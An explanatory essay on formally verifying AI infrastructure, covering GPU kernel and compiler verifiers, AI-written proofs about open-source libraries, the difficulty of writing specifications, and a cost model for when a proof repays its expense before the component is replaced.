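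In one faulty kernel, a loop stopped a step early, so the kernel added up only 32 of 64 values. The next operation returns almost zero for any sufficiently negative number, and both the correct and the faulty sums were usually negative enough. Across 400,000 simulated outputs, the correct and faulty results differed by at most 0.0005, within the test's tolerance of 0.01. Random testing would almost never have caught this bug, but the solver could find inputs that exposed it.

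Dirigo found 97.3% of the bugs within two minutes by checking a few positions. A full proof has to cover every position. The researchers completed full proofs for 1,646 programs, but estimated that some others would take up to seven years on a 40-core workstation. As with Volta, every proof assumes real-number arithmetic and fixed sizes.

In *Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker*, Taneja and St. John (2026) proved 16 optimised KernelBench kernels equivalent to their references. They also confirmed two bugs in kernels that had passed numerical tests. Their method handles only kernels without loops, which excludes FlashAttention.

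Volta and Dirigo also require that a kernel's branches and memory addresses don't depend on the numbers it processes. Expert routing and sparse attention break this rule because both use computed scores to decide which data to read. GPUVerify gives false alarms on many kernels that break it. Donaldson says such kernels were a minority in his benchmarks, but they are probably more common now that many models use these designs.

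### A formal description of PTX

PTX is Nvidia's assembly-like language for GPUs. CUDA, Triton and most other kernel languages compile to PTX, which an Nvidia tool then turns into machine code. A formal description of PTX can therefore stay useful when programmers switch languages.

Koska, Koska and Koska (2026), in *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness*, wrote such a description at their company, SF Tensor. In their model, each thread runs separately, and each memory read can return any value. The model then discards the combinations of values that Nvidia's memory rules forbid. A theorem about the kernel has to hold for every combination that remains.

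They illustrate this with two threads that divide two jobs between them. Each thread adds 1 to a counter and receives the counter's previous value in the same indivisible step. The thread that gets 0 writes 1 to *x*, and the one that gets 1 writes 2 to *y*. The order of the threads is unpredictable, but the memory rules don't allow both to receive the same number. Each job is therefore done exactly once, and the final values are always *x* = 1, *y* = 2 and a counter of 2. Volta can't analyse this program because its branches depend on a value from memory.

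The researchers also proved the correctness of several matrix multiplications, a form of FlashAttention and a small layer with two routed experts. Most of the theorems cover tensors of any size, sometimes with a condition such as a length that must be a multiple of 16. Their model includes the asynchronous copies and counters that GPUVerify's assumption excludes.

The kernels are small, however, and the researchers wrote them by hand for verification. Together they have 454 instructions and 34,034 lines of proof, or about 75 per instruction. The FlashAttention kernel uses one thread for each output number, so it lacks the cooperation between threads that makes the production versions fast. The proofs treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. They show that a kernel gives the right answer if it finishes, but not that it finishes. They also assume that the kernel never triggers behaviour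 that PTX leaves undefined, and that Nvidia's final compiler and the chip work correctly.

The description has to be updated as the language changes. NVIDIA's language manual, *PTX ISA* (2025), was at version 8.7 in February 2025, and Koska and colleagues were citing version 9.4 by October 2026. Their model covers 81 instruction forms but not Blackwell's matrix multiplication, which somebody would have to add before proving anything about FlashAttention-4. The memory rules have changed more slowly. Koska and colleagues built on *A Formal Analysis of the NVIDIA PTX Memory Consistency Model* (2019) and a 2022 extension for newer ways of accessing memory.

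### Kernels that people actually use

In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) picked ten kernels at random from popular open-source software for serving language models. Their tool, also called LARK, verified nine against PyTorch references, with AI agents writing the Lean proofs. The tenth had a previously unknown data race.

People check LARK's description of each GPU operation once per language, before any kernel exists. The team has done this for PTX, CUDA and AMD's language HIP. When a kernel changes, agents have to write a new proof, but people have to review new definitions only if the kernel uses a new operation. LARK works with exact numbers and doesn't detect writes outside the kernel's intended memory. Like GPUVerify, it divides kernels into phases at their barriers, so it probably suits conventional kernels better than the asynchronous ones for Hopper and Blackwell.

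TensorLean, from Columbia University and the security company CertiK, goes furthest in verifying current production code. In *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*, Sutter (2026) reports that the team checked 149 compiled kernel instances from unmodified source, including every kernel in FlashAttention-2, 3 and 4 and in DeepGEMM, DeepSeek's matrix-multiplication library. TensorLean proved 83 correct, and the other 66 led the team to 38 bugs.

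For each kernel, TensorLean builds a graph showing which events must finish before which others. Two conflicting accesses can race if no path in the graph connects them. The graph covers asynchronous copies as well as barriers. TensorLean found a race in FlashAttention-4 that never appeared in 17,760 test runs.

It also proves that the kernel terminates, leaves other memory alone and gives a result within a stated tolerance of the mathematical one, including rounding error. Thirteen of the 38 bugs were at least partly numerical, and a tool that uses exact numbers would probably have missed many of those. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* also covers rounding, but Koska and colleagues note that its method treats functions such as the exponential as black boxes, so it presumably couldn't verify FlashAttention-4's replacement of some exponentials with a polynomial.

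TensorLean has 10,278 lines of specifications for 151,285 lines of kernel source. Each specification keeps the mathematics separate from the memory layout and the tolerance. FlashAttention-2, 3 and 4 compute the same function, so engineers moving to a new version could in principle keep the mathematical part and rewrite the rest. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues concluded earlier in 2026 that verifying optimised production kernels directly was impractical. TensorLean's results are strong evidence against that, at least for attention and matrix multiplication.

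### Compilers

A machine-learning compiler speeds up a model partly by applying rewrite rules, which replace one expression with an equivalent one that takes less computation. For example, it can remove a step that reverses a list if the next step adds up the list's elements. The rule should work for tensors of any size and number of dimensions, but a solver can't check infinitely many cases one at a time.

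TensorRight, which researchers at the University of Illinois, Google and other institutions published in 2025, avoids this problem. For each rule, it calculates how many dimensions need to be checked. If the rule holds for every case up to that number, it holds for all tensors, so an SMT solver can prove the rule by checking a finite list of cases. TensorRight proved 115 of 175 rules from the simplifier in XLA, the compiler that Google uses for its own AI chips. The closest earlier automatic tool could express only 18 of them.

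The researchers translated the rules into TensorRight's own language, so XLA's actual code could still implement a correct rule wrongly. But a proved rule doesn't depend on any particular model, so a new architecture needs a new proof only if its developers add rules or operations. The optimiser *SuperTensor-lean* takes a similar approach, with a Lean proof for every rewrite rule.

Many proofs stop where a framework calls GPU code. *TorchLean* lets researchers define, train and verify neural networks in Lean, but on a GPU it relies on PyTorch's C++ library for arithmetic. The paper states that its proofs do not cover this code.

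### Training on many chips

Large models don't fit on one chip, so engineers split the work. To multiply matrices *A* and *B* on two chips, they can cut *A* into a left half *A*₁ and a right half *A*₂, and *B* into a top half *B*₁ and a bottom half *B*₂. One chip computes *A*₁*B*₁ and the other *A*₂*B*₂. The product *AB* is the sum of the two results, so the chips have to exchange and add them. If the engineers leave out this addition, each chip still has a matrix of the right shape, so training may continue for a long time with wrong numbers.

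TrainVerify compares such a plan with the original model symbolically. A frontier model has too many numbers to do this at full size, so TrainVerify first shrinks the tensors. Operations like matrix multiplication treat every row and column the same way, and the researchers show when a proof for the small tensors also holds for the large ones. TrainVerify also divides the model into stages that it can check in parallel. The researchers used it to verify training plans for Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion).

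Each TrainVerify proof covers one model and one way of dividing it across GPUs. If engineers divide the model differently, they have to rerun the tool. If they switch to linear attention, someone first has to define the new operation and explain how to shrink it. TrainVerify uses exact arithmetic and checks only the plan for dividing the model, so the GPU kernels and communication library that carry out the plan could still be wrong.

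*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* comes closer to deployed software. Its tool checked a 405-billion-parameter Llama model in minutes and found five previously unknown bugs in Amazon's production frameworks. The tool saves time by reusing its work on identical layers, so it should save less on models that mix several kinds of layer.

### Serving

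Keystone, a collaboration between Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland, aims to build verified software for serving language models. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds it through a 2026 call for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, with AI doing much of the work. Donaldson worries that customers whose queries share a GPU could see each other's data, or that an attacker could stop the service. By late 2026 he had published Keystone's plans but no verified components.

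The project would have to prove that several optimisations leave the model's answers unchanged. For example, if two prompts begin with the same text, the server can store the keys and values for that text once and reuse them. This doesn't change the answers because what a transformer stores for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The same argument works for sliding-window attention and for the fixed-size table in linear attention, so a proof that relied only on this property could still hold after most of the recent changes to attention. It would not cover DeepSeek's approximate cache, which deliberately changes the stored values.

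### How close is this to a frontier laboratory's own software?

DeepSeek is the clearest case of production code being checked, because it publishes much of its software and some of that software has been checked directly. TensorLean checked DeepSeek's matrix-multiplication library and found two bugs. LARK's ten kernels and the FlashAttention kernels are also production code, although a laboratory may run modified versions. Most of the other results concern benchmarks, hand-written examples or translations of the original code.

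None of these projects covers the private kernels and training software behind the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Nvidia researchers worked with Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2025) on a system for verifying AI-written kernels, but its equivalence proofs cover only kernels that process each element separately. *Toward a Formally Correct Simulator, Assembler, and Verifier* describes about 200,000 lines of Lean for Trainium, an Amazon chip that Anthropic uses. The project has formal descriptions of the chip's computing units, but only the beginnings of a verified compiler. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Anthropic has also worked on verification with the company Theorem, but for ordinary open-source software.

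The proofs also depend on a description of a chip whose design Nvidia or Amazon keeps private. *Modular Deductive Verification of a GPU Hardware Implementation* (Lee, 2026) closes this gap for Mangrove, a research GPU, with a machine-checked proof about its hardware design. Only the chipmakers could do the same for the GPUs that laboratories buy.

### Which results could outlive an architecture?

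The work needed after a change depends on how general each result is and how much of it a computer can redo:

| Result | Covers at once | After a move to a new GPU | After a change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUVerify | Every pair of threads | Needs a new method if the code is asynchronous | Rerun on the new kernels |
| Volta and Dirigo | All input values at one size | Add new instructions and rerun | Write a new reference, if memory use doesn't depend on data |
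| PTX theorems | Most sizes, for one hand-written kernel | Add instructions and prove the new kernel | Prove a new kernel |
| LARK | All input values at the declared sizes | Describe new operations; agents write new proofs | Write a new PyTorch reference; agents write new proofs |
| TensorLean | All threads and loop steps in one compiled instance | Add instructions, change the layout and rerun | Write a new specification and rerun |
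| TensorRight | Every size and number of dimensions | Nothing, unless the compiler adds rules | Nothing, unless the model needs new rules |
| TrainVerify | One model and one plan, with shrunken tensors | Rerun if the plan changes | Define new operations and rerun |

TensorRight's rules have the best chance of lasting, because they describe mathematics that doesn't depend on the chip or the model. The PTX theorems are also general in size, but new hardware can still make them obsolete. About half of their proof lines concern a single matrix multiplication for Hopper. Its theorem covers inputs of many lengths, but the code relies on the instruction that Nvidia dropped in Hopper's successor, Blackwell.

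TensorLean's proofs are tied to particular compiled code, but they may take less work to keep current than SF Tensor's. An engineer who edits a kernel can compile it and run the tool again, whereas rewriting one of SF Tensor's kernels may require thousands of new lines of proof. For code that changes every few months, automation matters more than how many tensor sizes each theorem covers.

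## How far has AI lowered the cost of writing and redoing proofs?

Language models wrote many of the 2026 proofs about GPU kernels, but the largest test of their abilities concerns ordinary software. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that verification no longer has to take experts years. Jason Gross, who led the work on compact proofs about small transformers, is one of its 15 authors.

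### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

The project started from existing fuzz tests. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source libraries. Each library has one or more small test programs, or entry points, that take a string of bytes and pass it to the library's code.

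Suppose a library reads a name from a file. One byte gives the name's length, *n*, and the code copies the next *n* bytes into a 64-byte buffer. A fuzzer will soon try *n* = 200 and find that the code writes past the end. But if the faulty code runs only when an earlier four-byte field has one particular value, a purely random input reaches it about once in 4.3 billion tries.

Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a theorem of this form:

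For every input shorter than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing cannot cover them all. In the example, Claude would have to prove that *n* is at most 64 whenever the program starts copying, whatever else the file contains. If the code never checks *n*, the theorem is false, and the attempt to prove it should reveal the bug.

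"Does not crash" means the same thing for every library, so nobody had to specify what a valid XML file or image looks like. Some tests can yield stronger theorems. For example, if a test compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output matches the original input, the theorem guarantees that compression loses no data.

The proofs are about RISC-V machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of Rocq for an 18,000-instruction program, or 33 lines per instruction. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports about 180 million lines for the proofs of all 239 entry points. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) gives a billion lines for the same project, so the total may depend on what one counts.

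Even the lower figure is 900 times the length of seL4's first proof. Nobody could repair that much proof by hand, so a team that adopts such proofs will depend on AI to redo them when the code changes.

### What Claude found and proved

According to OpenNET, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. Where Claude changed the code, the theorem holds for the corrected version, so users get the guarantee only after they adopt the fix. Claude failed to prove some targets. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those, along with the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, and has invited others to check the work.

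Two smaller results established more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format. It also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behaviour.

For the main result, the researchers modelled each program as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a RISC-V processor running Linux, and all the library code had to be inside the program file. They did not cover errors that arise when threads interact, so the method does not yet apply to GPU kernels and inference servers, which run many threads at once. It also does not yet apply to loading a large model's weights, which can take up hundreds of gigabytes, far above the 64 MB limit.

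Most data-centre processors use x86 or Arm instructions rather than RISC-V. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented an end-to-end proof about a Linux program compiled for 64-bit x86. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 produced the proof by combining frontier models with expert guidance. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind and says that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V. The proof shows that an x86 program can be verified this way, but it covers only one program, so it doesn't show that anyone can yet verify hundreds of them.

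### How much cheaper?

If all 15 researchers had worked full time for three weeks, they would have spent 45 person-weeks, or about one person-day per entry point. This rough estimate of human labour excludes computing costs and any earlier work on tools, and some researchers may have contributed much less.

The first seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, and Microsoft's *Project Everest* reports roughly three person-years for a body of verified cryptographic code. Those proofs show that the code computes the right thing, whereas even a program that exits immediately without reading its input would satisfy Anthropic's theorem. Comparing seL4's 20 person-years with Anthropic's one person-day would therefore greatly exaggerate the labor saved.

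Other projects allow a fairer comparison, because somebody estimated how long the same task would take by hand. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI proved the correctness of 97% of 1,276 translations from Rocq to Lean. The project took about two person-days of human work. Theorem estimated that it would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand, and so reported a 350-fold speedup. But Theorem sells this kind of work and made the estimate itself. Proving a translation of existing mathematics correct is also probably easier than verifying a system in C.

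Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had been working together on a formal proof since 2024. Unlike most software specifications, though, the theorem takes one line to state, and nobody disputes what it means.

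Models are also getting cheaper to run. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the new model costs 40% less to run on typical work than its predecessor, Opus 5. If the same saving applies to proof writing, this one release would cut the computing part of *c*, the work needed to write a whole proof again, by 40%.

AI also reduces the need for specialists, who have always been scarce. With AI's help, Donaldson proved a result about random test generation and Turing machines in Lean, which he had never used before. He found the frontier models of late 2025, particularly Claude Opus 4.5, much better at formal proof than earlier ones. But he was already an expert in formal methods, and someone without that background might not notice that they had proved the wrong theorem.

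### Proofs about harder code

Galois, the company that helped verify Amazon's s2n, is trying to prove a stronger guarantee about deployed code. Galois' *High Voltage* sets out a plan to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel that perform the WireGuard handshake, in which two computers agree on keys for an encrypted connection. Galois and its partner, Math, Inc., want to prove that the code is memory safe and that it follows the protocol. RAND, a research institute, conceived and funded the project.

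Galois uses VST, a mature set of tools for proving C programs correct in Rocq, while Math, Inc. uses newer tools in Lean. Both companies hope to reduce person-years of work to days or weeks, and they promise either a finished proof or a detailed account of what stopped them. Neither has appeared on the project page, so High Voltage is not yet evidence of lower costs.

Another team has already used VST and AI agents on real C code. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports 22 theorems about parts of a widely used compression library. The agents needed 1,595 working sessions, about 72 per theorem. People controlled the specifications throughout, so the process was much less automatic than Anthropic's totals might suggest.

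Harmonic, a company that has used AI to write mathematical proofs, has also verified C programs and hardware designs. Keles lists this work among the first signs that such companies can produce economic value outside mathematics. But these examples are little evidence about cost without figures for the size of the programs or the work involved.

### Can AI keep proofs up to date?

For a component that changes every few weeks, the cost of redoing a proof matters more than the cost of the first one. The liblzma project is somewhat encouraging because its agents updated the existing proofs when people approved a change to a specification or to the model of the code. But those changes arose during one verification project, not from years of ordinary development.

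The Anthropic study allows a rough estimate of the work needed to keep proofs up to date as software changes. If its 239 proofs took three weeks, Claude wrote about 80 a week. At that rate, it could rewrite every proof from scratch and keep up if every library had a new release once a month. If every library changed five times a week and each change required new proofs, Claude would need to write about 1,200 proofs a week, 15 times as many. To increase the rate, the team could buy more computing power or reuse the parts of each proof that a small edit doesn't affect. The team also spent some of those three weeks on work it would not have to repeat.

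AI also speeds up changes to the code. According to Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5.5, one early tester completed a 680,000-line code migration in less than a day. At seL4's ratio of 23 lines of proof to one line of code, verifying that much code would take about 16 million lines of proof. Claude wrote 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and at that speed 16 million would take about two weeks. This comparison mixes different languages and kinds of proof, but it suggests that a laboratory using AI for both jobs could still rewrite its code much faster than it could re-verify it.

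Amazon's s2n still has a better record of keeping proofs current as code changes than any of these AI projects. But its proofs cover a small amount of code with a very stable specification, and conventional tools reran them. None of the AI projects followed a busy codebase for months and recorded how long each repair took, so they haven't shown that AI can keep proofs current while developers change a large system every day.

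### Irving's predictions for 2027

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, predicted that by the end of 2027 there would be proofs that the C compilers Clang and GCC are correct, that Linux is free of memory errors, and that an entire chip is correct. He added a caveat about specifications written by AI.

Six months later, researchers have made progress on small parts of each goal. Clang and GCC are far larger than CompCert, and none of the work described here comes close to covering either. But proofs about compiled code make a verified compiler less necessary, because they cover the code actually produced, including any errors the compiler introduced. Anthropic's and Zellic's projects both took this approach.

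Claude has verified Linux's zlib code, and Galois is working on 1,200 lines of its WireGuard code. The whole kernel has tens of millions of lines, and much of it runs on several processor cores at once, which Anthropic's single-threaded model doesn't cover. Lee's proof about the Mangrove research GPU and Harmonic's work on hardware designs are steps towards the third prediction, but commercial chips are much larger and their designs are usually secret.

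Progress on all three could speed up suddenly if the models keep improving as they have since late 2025. The predictions also differ in how much must be specified. "No memory errors" is a short specification that is nearly the same for every program, but a proof about a compiler needs a precise description of the C language, and a proof about a chip needs a precise description of everything the chip should do.

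### Have specifications become the bottleneck?

Mike Dodds argued in Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025) that verifying a system with a good specification is "not difficult, merely expensive". He thinks a verified GCC is only a matter of money. But nobody knows how to write down what a web browser should do, and he suspects that no precise and coherent specification is possible.

Dodds thinks the most useful specifications use simple mathematics and help people reason about the system. They describe what happens at a clear boundary, designers and users agree on them, and they change little as the system evolves. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels meet these conditions, so they account for most of verification's successes. Dodds considers them a tiny and unrepresentative share of software. If he is right, AI can make proofs almost free and still leave most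 programs unverified.

Runtime Verification, another company that sells verification, made a similar case after AI had become much better at proofs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that AI and formal methods together find real bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts asking Claude to formalise a codebase. But when Claude is used this way, it writes the description of the program, the specification and the proof, and the checker can find mistakes only in the proof.

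A program's formal description can be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database etcd implements Raft, an algorithm that keeps several servers' records consistent. Claude essentially returned the description from the original Raft paper, which passed every check even though it had little in common with etcd's code. A model's description of another system, ZooKeeper, kept old votes that the real program overwrites. Frontier models scored close to 100% on syntax but only around 46% on agreement with the code.

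The formal statement of a theorem can also be wrong. Another benchmark deliberately included the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). An AI system translated the claim into Lean but made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the translation even though the original claim is false. In a third study, 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original.

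People make mistakes in specifications too. Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in libcrux, a verified cryptographic library, after its developer, Cryspen, said nobody had found any in the verified code. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, the main post-quantum method for agreeing on keys, and the third was in a proof that Cryspen's documentation described as complete. The two companies were in a bitter public dispute, but the example is still troubling because ML-KEM has a detailed public standard and cryptography is supposed to be easy to specify.

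A verified version of zlib written in Lean shows how a correct theorem can leave a gap. Its main guarantee is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original (kirancodes.me). This covers only files the compressor produced, not ones an attacker wrote. A Claude agent ran the library about 105 million times over a weekend and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs (jmason.ie, 2026). One let an attacker stop the service and came from a missing specification. The other was in the unverified software that runs Lean programs.

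In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) examines a similar problem in a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The developers had announced a project to verify all of the system's core components, but the proofs established security properties only for certain parts.

### Getting specifications without writing each one

Verifiers have several replies to this argument, most of which involve reusing something that already exists. The Anthropic study reused fuzz tests. Developers had already decided which functions to test and what counted as a failure, so 123 libraries needed no specification written from scratch. This works well for crashes, but the proofs can cover only what the tests check.

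In lf-lean, Theorem used a program that generates the specification for every translation. People review the generator once, so the review work doesn't grow with the number of translations. A laboratory could do something similar for GPU kernels by applying a single definition of equivalence to every new version. But a generator is only useful when there are many tasks of the same kind, and a mistake in it would affect all of them.

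An old program can also serve as the specification for a new one. R2C2, the tool in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026), uses AI to help prove that a Rust translation behaves like the original C program. The researchers evaluated it on 519 C programs. Nobody has to write down separately what the C program should do, but any mistake in it becomes part of the specification. Users also have to trust R2C2's descriptions of 103 library functions and built-in operations.

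Engineers can test whether a new specification matches the real system, which a proof cannot check, although testing can't rule out every mismatch. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the formal description and the program on the same random inputs and comparing the results. Python has no complete formal specification, so Anthropic tested its Python interpreter this way against the standard version of Python. The two agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and the 850 or so differences were known edge cases.

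Writing a specification can be worth the effort even without a proof. Category Labs, a blockchain developer, started modelling a rule about account balances before anyone had written the code. Its engineers found the first mistake in the design within a few weeks, according to the company's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*. They later proved that the real C++ function matches their model.

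These replies apply best to programs that already have tests, an older version or a public standard. They don't answer Dodds's objection about the browser, because testing a description against an existing browser would only show how the browser behaves now, which may differ from how it should behave.

### Which AI components have short specifications?

Dodds's conditions divide the parts of an AI system quite sharply:

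| Component | Short specification | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | Each output is a sum of products | How much rounding error to allow |
| Attention kernel | The softmax formula | Rounding, and which tokens a sparse version should select |
| Plan for distributed training | The result matches the undivided model | How much the order of additions may change it |
| Communication library | Every chip receives the sum of all the chips' numbers | What should happen if a chip or connection fails |
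| Hypervisor | No virtual machine can read or alter another's memory | Leaks through timing |
| Tokeniser or image decoder | No input causes a crash or memory error | Whether the output is right |
| Inference server | The answers follow the model's definition | Approximate caches, waiting times and priorities between users |
| Filter for training data | None that people agree on | Which data is good or harmful |
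| Model behaviour | None | Nearly everything people want from it |

Tokenisers, which split text into tokens, and image decoders are probably the closest to what Anthropic has already verified. They process untrusted input, often in a single thread, and a guarantee that they do not crash would be useful. A laboratory could try the method on them without waiting for a formal description of a GPU.

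Inference servers are harder to classify. Donaldson's Keystone project relies on a clear definition of what a transformer should compute, but a commercial server also decides which requests to run first and when to drop one. Engineers change these scheduling rules to suit customers and hardware, so the rules are unlikely to be stable. It would make sense to verify the calculation and the separation between users, and leave the scheduling rules out of the specification.

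AI is best suited to redoing proofs for GPU kernels, because the code changes far more often than the formula it computes, so AI doesn't have to write a new specification each time. Sparse attention is less suitable, because every new design needs a new rule for choosing tokens, and there is no mathematical definition of the right choice. Laboratories judge those rules by how well the trained model performs.

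## When does a proof repay its cost before the component is replaced?

As proofs get cheaper, they become more likely to repay their cost, but a laboratory can also save money by waiting. A simple cost model can take account of that saving, how often the component is replaced, and the harm it might do unverified while the laboratory waits. The model is illustrative, and its dollar figures are assumptions, not estimates for any real component.

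| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *C* | Cost of writing the whole proof today |
| *b* | Yearly value of having a valid proof about the version in use |
| *r* | Discount rate, the yearly rate at which later money counts for less |
| *g* | Yearly rate at which the cost of proof falls |
| λ | Replacement rate |
| ρ | Share of the proof that engineers must redo at each replacement |
| *L* | Lead time, in years |

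The earlier maintenance formula, *r* × *f* × *c*, becomes λ × ρ × *C* here because economists use *r* for the discount rate.

### How often a valid proof exists

Suppose replacements arrive at random, λ times a year on average, and engineers need *L* years to update the proof after each one. The version in use today has a valid proof only if nobody has replaced the component in the past *L* years. If we divide those years into *n* short intervals, the chance of no replacement in one interval is about 1 − λ*L*/*n*, so the chance of none in all *n* is about (1 − λ*L*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λ*L*) as *n* grows.

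With one replacement a year on average, a three-year lead time gives valid proofs only 5% of the time. The figure is 37% for a one-year lead time and 96% for a two-week lead time.

If replacements came on a fixed schedule instead, the share would be 1 − λ*L*, or zero if the lead time exceeded the gap between releases. The random model still gives 37% for yearly releases and a one-year lead time, because some versions last much longer than a year. Real release dates are neither random nor perfectly regular. Engineers who see the new code before its release can start early, which shortens *L*.

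### The rule for starting

The laboratory can decide whether to start the proof today by comparing that choice with starting after a short delay of *h* years. The delay loses about *b*·e^(−λ*L*)·*h* in protection but saves money in three ways. The laboratory keeps its money for longer, which is worth *rCh*. It pays a lower price for the proof, which saves *gCh*. It also avoids repairing the proof after any replacement of the component during the delay, which saves ρλ*Ch* on average.

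Dividing by *h* gives the rule. Start when

*b*·e^(−λ*L*) ≥ *C*(*r* + *g* + ρλ)

The left side is the protection the laboratory gets in an average year, after allowing for the periods when the proof is out of date. The right side is the yearly cost of owning a proof now instead of later. (The rule ignores discounting during the lead time, which would reduce the left side by about 5% for each year of lead time at a 5% discount rate.)

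Suppose every replacement destroys the whole proof (ρ = 1) and *r*, *g* and *L* are negligible. The rule then becomes *b*/λ ≥ *C*. Since 1/λ is the component's average lifetime, the proof has to repay its cost within that time. If each replacement destroys only a tenth of the proof, the laboratory can spread the cost over about ten versions.

Economists use nearly the same formula for machines. In 1963 Dale Jorgenson described the "user cost of capital", which is what a firm in effect pays each year to use equipment it owns. Lecture notes from City College Kolkata give it as

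*c* = *q*(δ + *r*) − *q̇*

Here *q* is the price of the machine, δ is the rate at which it wears out and *q̇* is the yearly change in its price. If the price falls at rate *g*, then *q̇* is −*gq*, and the formula becomes *c* = *q*(*r* + *g* + δ). For a proof, *q* is *C* and δ is ρλ, because churn destroys part of the proof each year.

Jorgenson treated price changes as temporary and dropped the *q̇* term. Dropping it would be a serious mistake for proofs if AI keeps making them cheaper, because *g* could then be the largest term.

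### Some assumed numbers

Take a proof that costs $10 million, with a 5% discount rate and one replacement a year that destroys half of the proof. If proof costs are constant and the lead time is negligible, the yearly benefit must reach 10 × (0.05 + 0.5) = $5.5 million before the laboratory should start. If proof costs halve every year, *g* is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the required benefit is about $12.4 million. Longer lead times raise it further:

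| Cost of proof | Lead time | Share of time with a valid proof | Yearly benefit needed to start now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Negligible | 100% | $5.5 million |
| Halves yearly | Negligible | 100% | $12.4 million |
| Halves yearly | Two weeks | 96% | $12.9 million |
| Halves yearly | One year | 37% | $34 million |
| Halves yearly | Three years | 5% | $250 million |

The calculation makes long projects look a little worse than they are, because it assumes that a repair takes as long as the first proof. If redoing half the proof took half a year instead of a full year, the $34 million would fall to about $20 million.

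The part of a hypervisor that separates virtual machines changes slowly. Suppose it has one relevant replacement every ten years, each replacement invalidates a fifth of the proof, and the lead time is two years. A valid proof then exists 82% of the time. The laboratory should start if the benefit exceeds about $0.9 million a year when proof costs are constant, or $9.3 million a year when they halve yearly.

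The chance that this component will soon be replaced hardly affects whether to delay the proof. Falling proof costs account for about nine-tenths of the right side of the rule, so the best argument for waiting is that the proof will soon be cheaper.

A GPU kernel can be worth verifying even if programmers replace it every month. Suppose a proof costs $100,000, takes a day and has to be redone from scratch for each new version. With proof costs still halving every year, the required benefit is about $1.3 million a year. If engineers or AI agents can reuse 95% of each proof, the required benefit drops to about $140,000 a year.

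### Repaying the cost and choosing the best date

A proof can repay its cost many times over and still be worth postponing. In the $10 million example with yearly halving and negligible lead time, suppose the laboratory will need the component indefinitely. Writing the proof and keeping it repaired costs about $16.7 million in present value, since later repairs become very cheap. At a 5% discount rate, a benefit of about $0.84 million a year is enough to repay that, but under the rule the laboratory should not start until the benefit reaches $12.4 million a year.

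With a benefit of $5 million a year, the best plan is to wait about 16 months. In today's money, the laboratory loses about $6.4 million of protection during the delay but saves $10.4 million on proofs, a net gain of about $4 million. The project would still earn roughly $83 million if it started immediately, so under these assumptions starting somewhat early is a much smaller mistake than never starting.

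### Uncertainty and the option to wait

In the model, all seven numbers are known. When they are uncertain, waiting has an extra benefit, because the laboratory may learn that it doesn't want the proof. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) illustrates this with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%.

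The firm's expected profit, in today's money, is $300 if it builds now and $386 if it waits a year and builds only if the price rises. By waiting, the firm gives up a year's revenue but avoids owning a factory it would regret. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost revenue would matter more, and the firm should build now.

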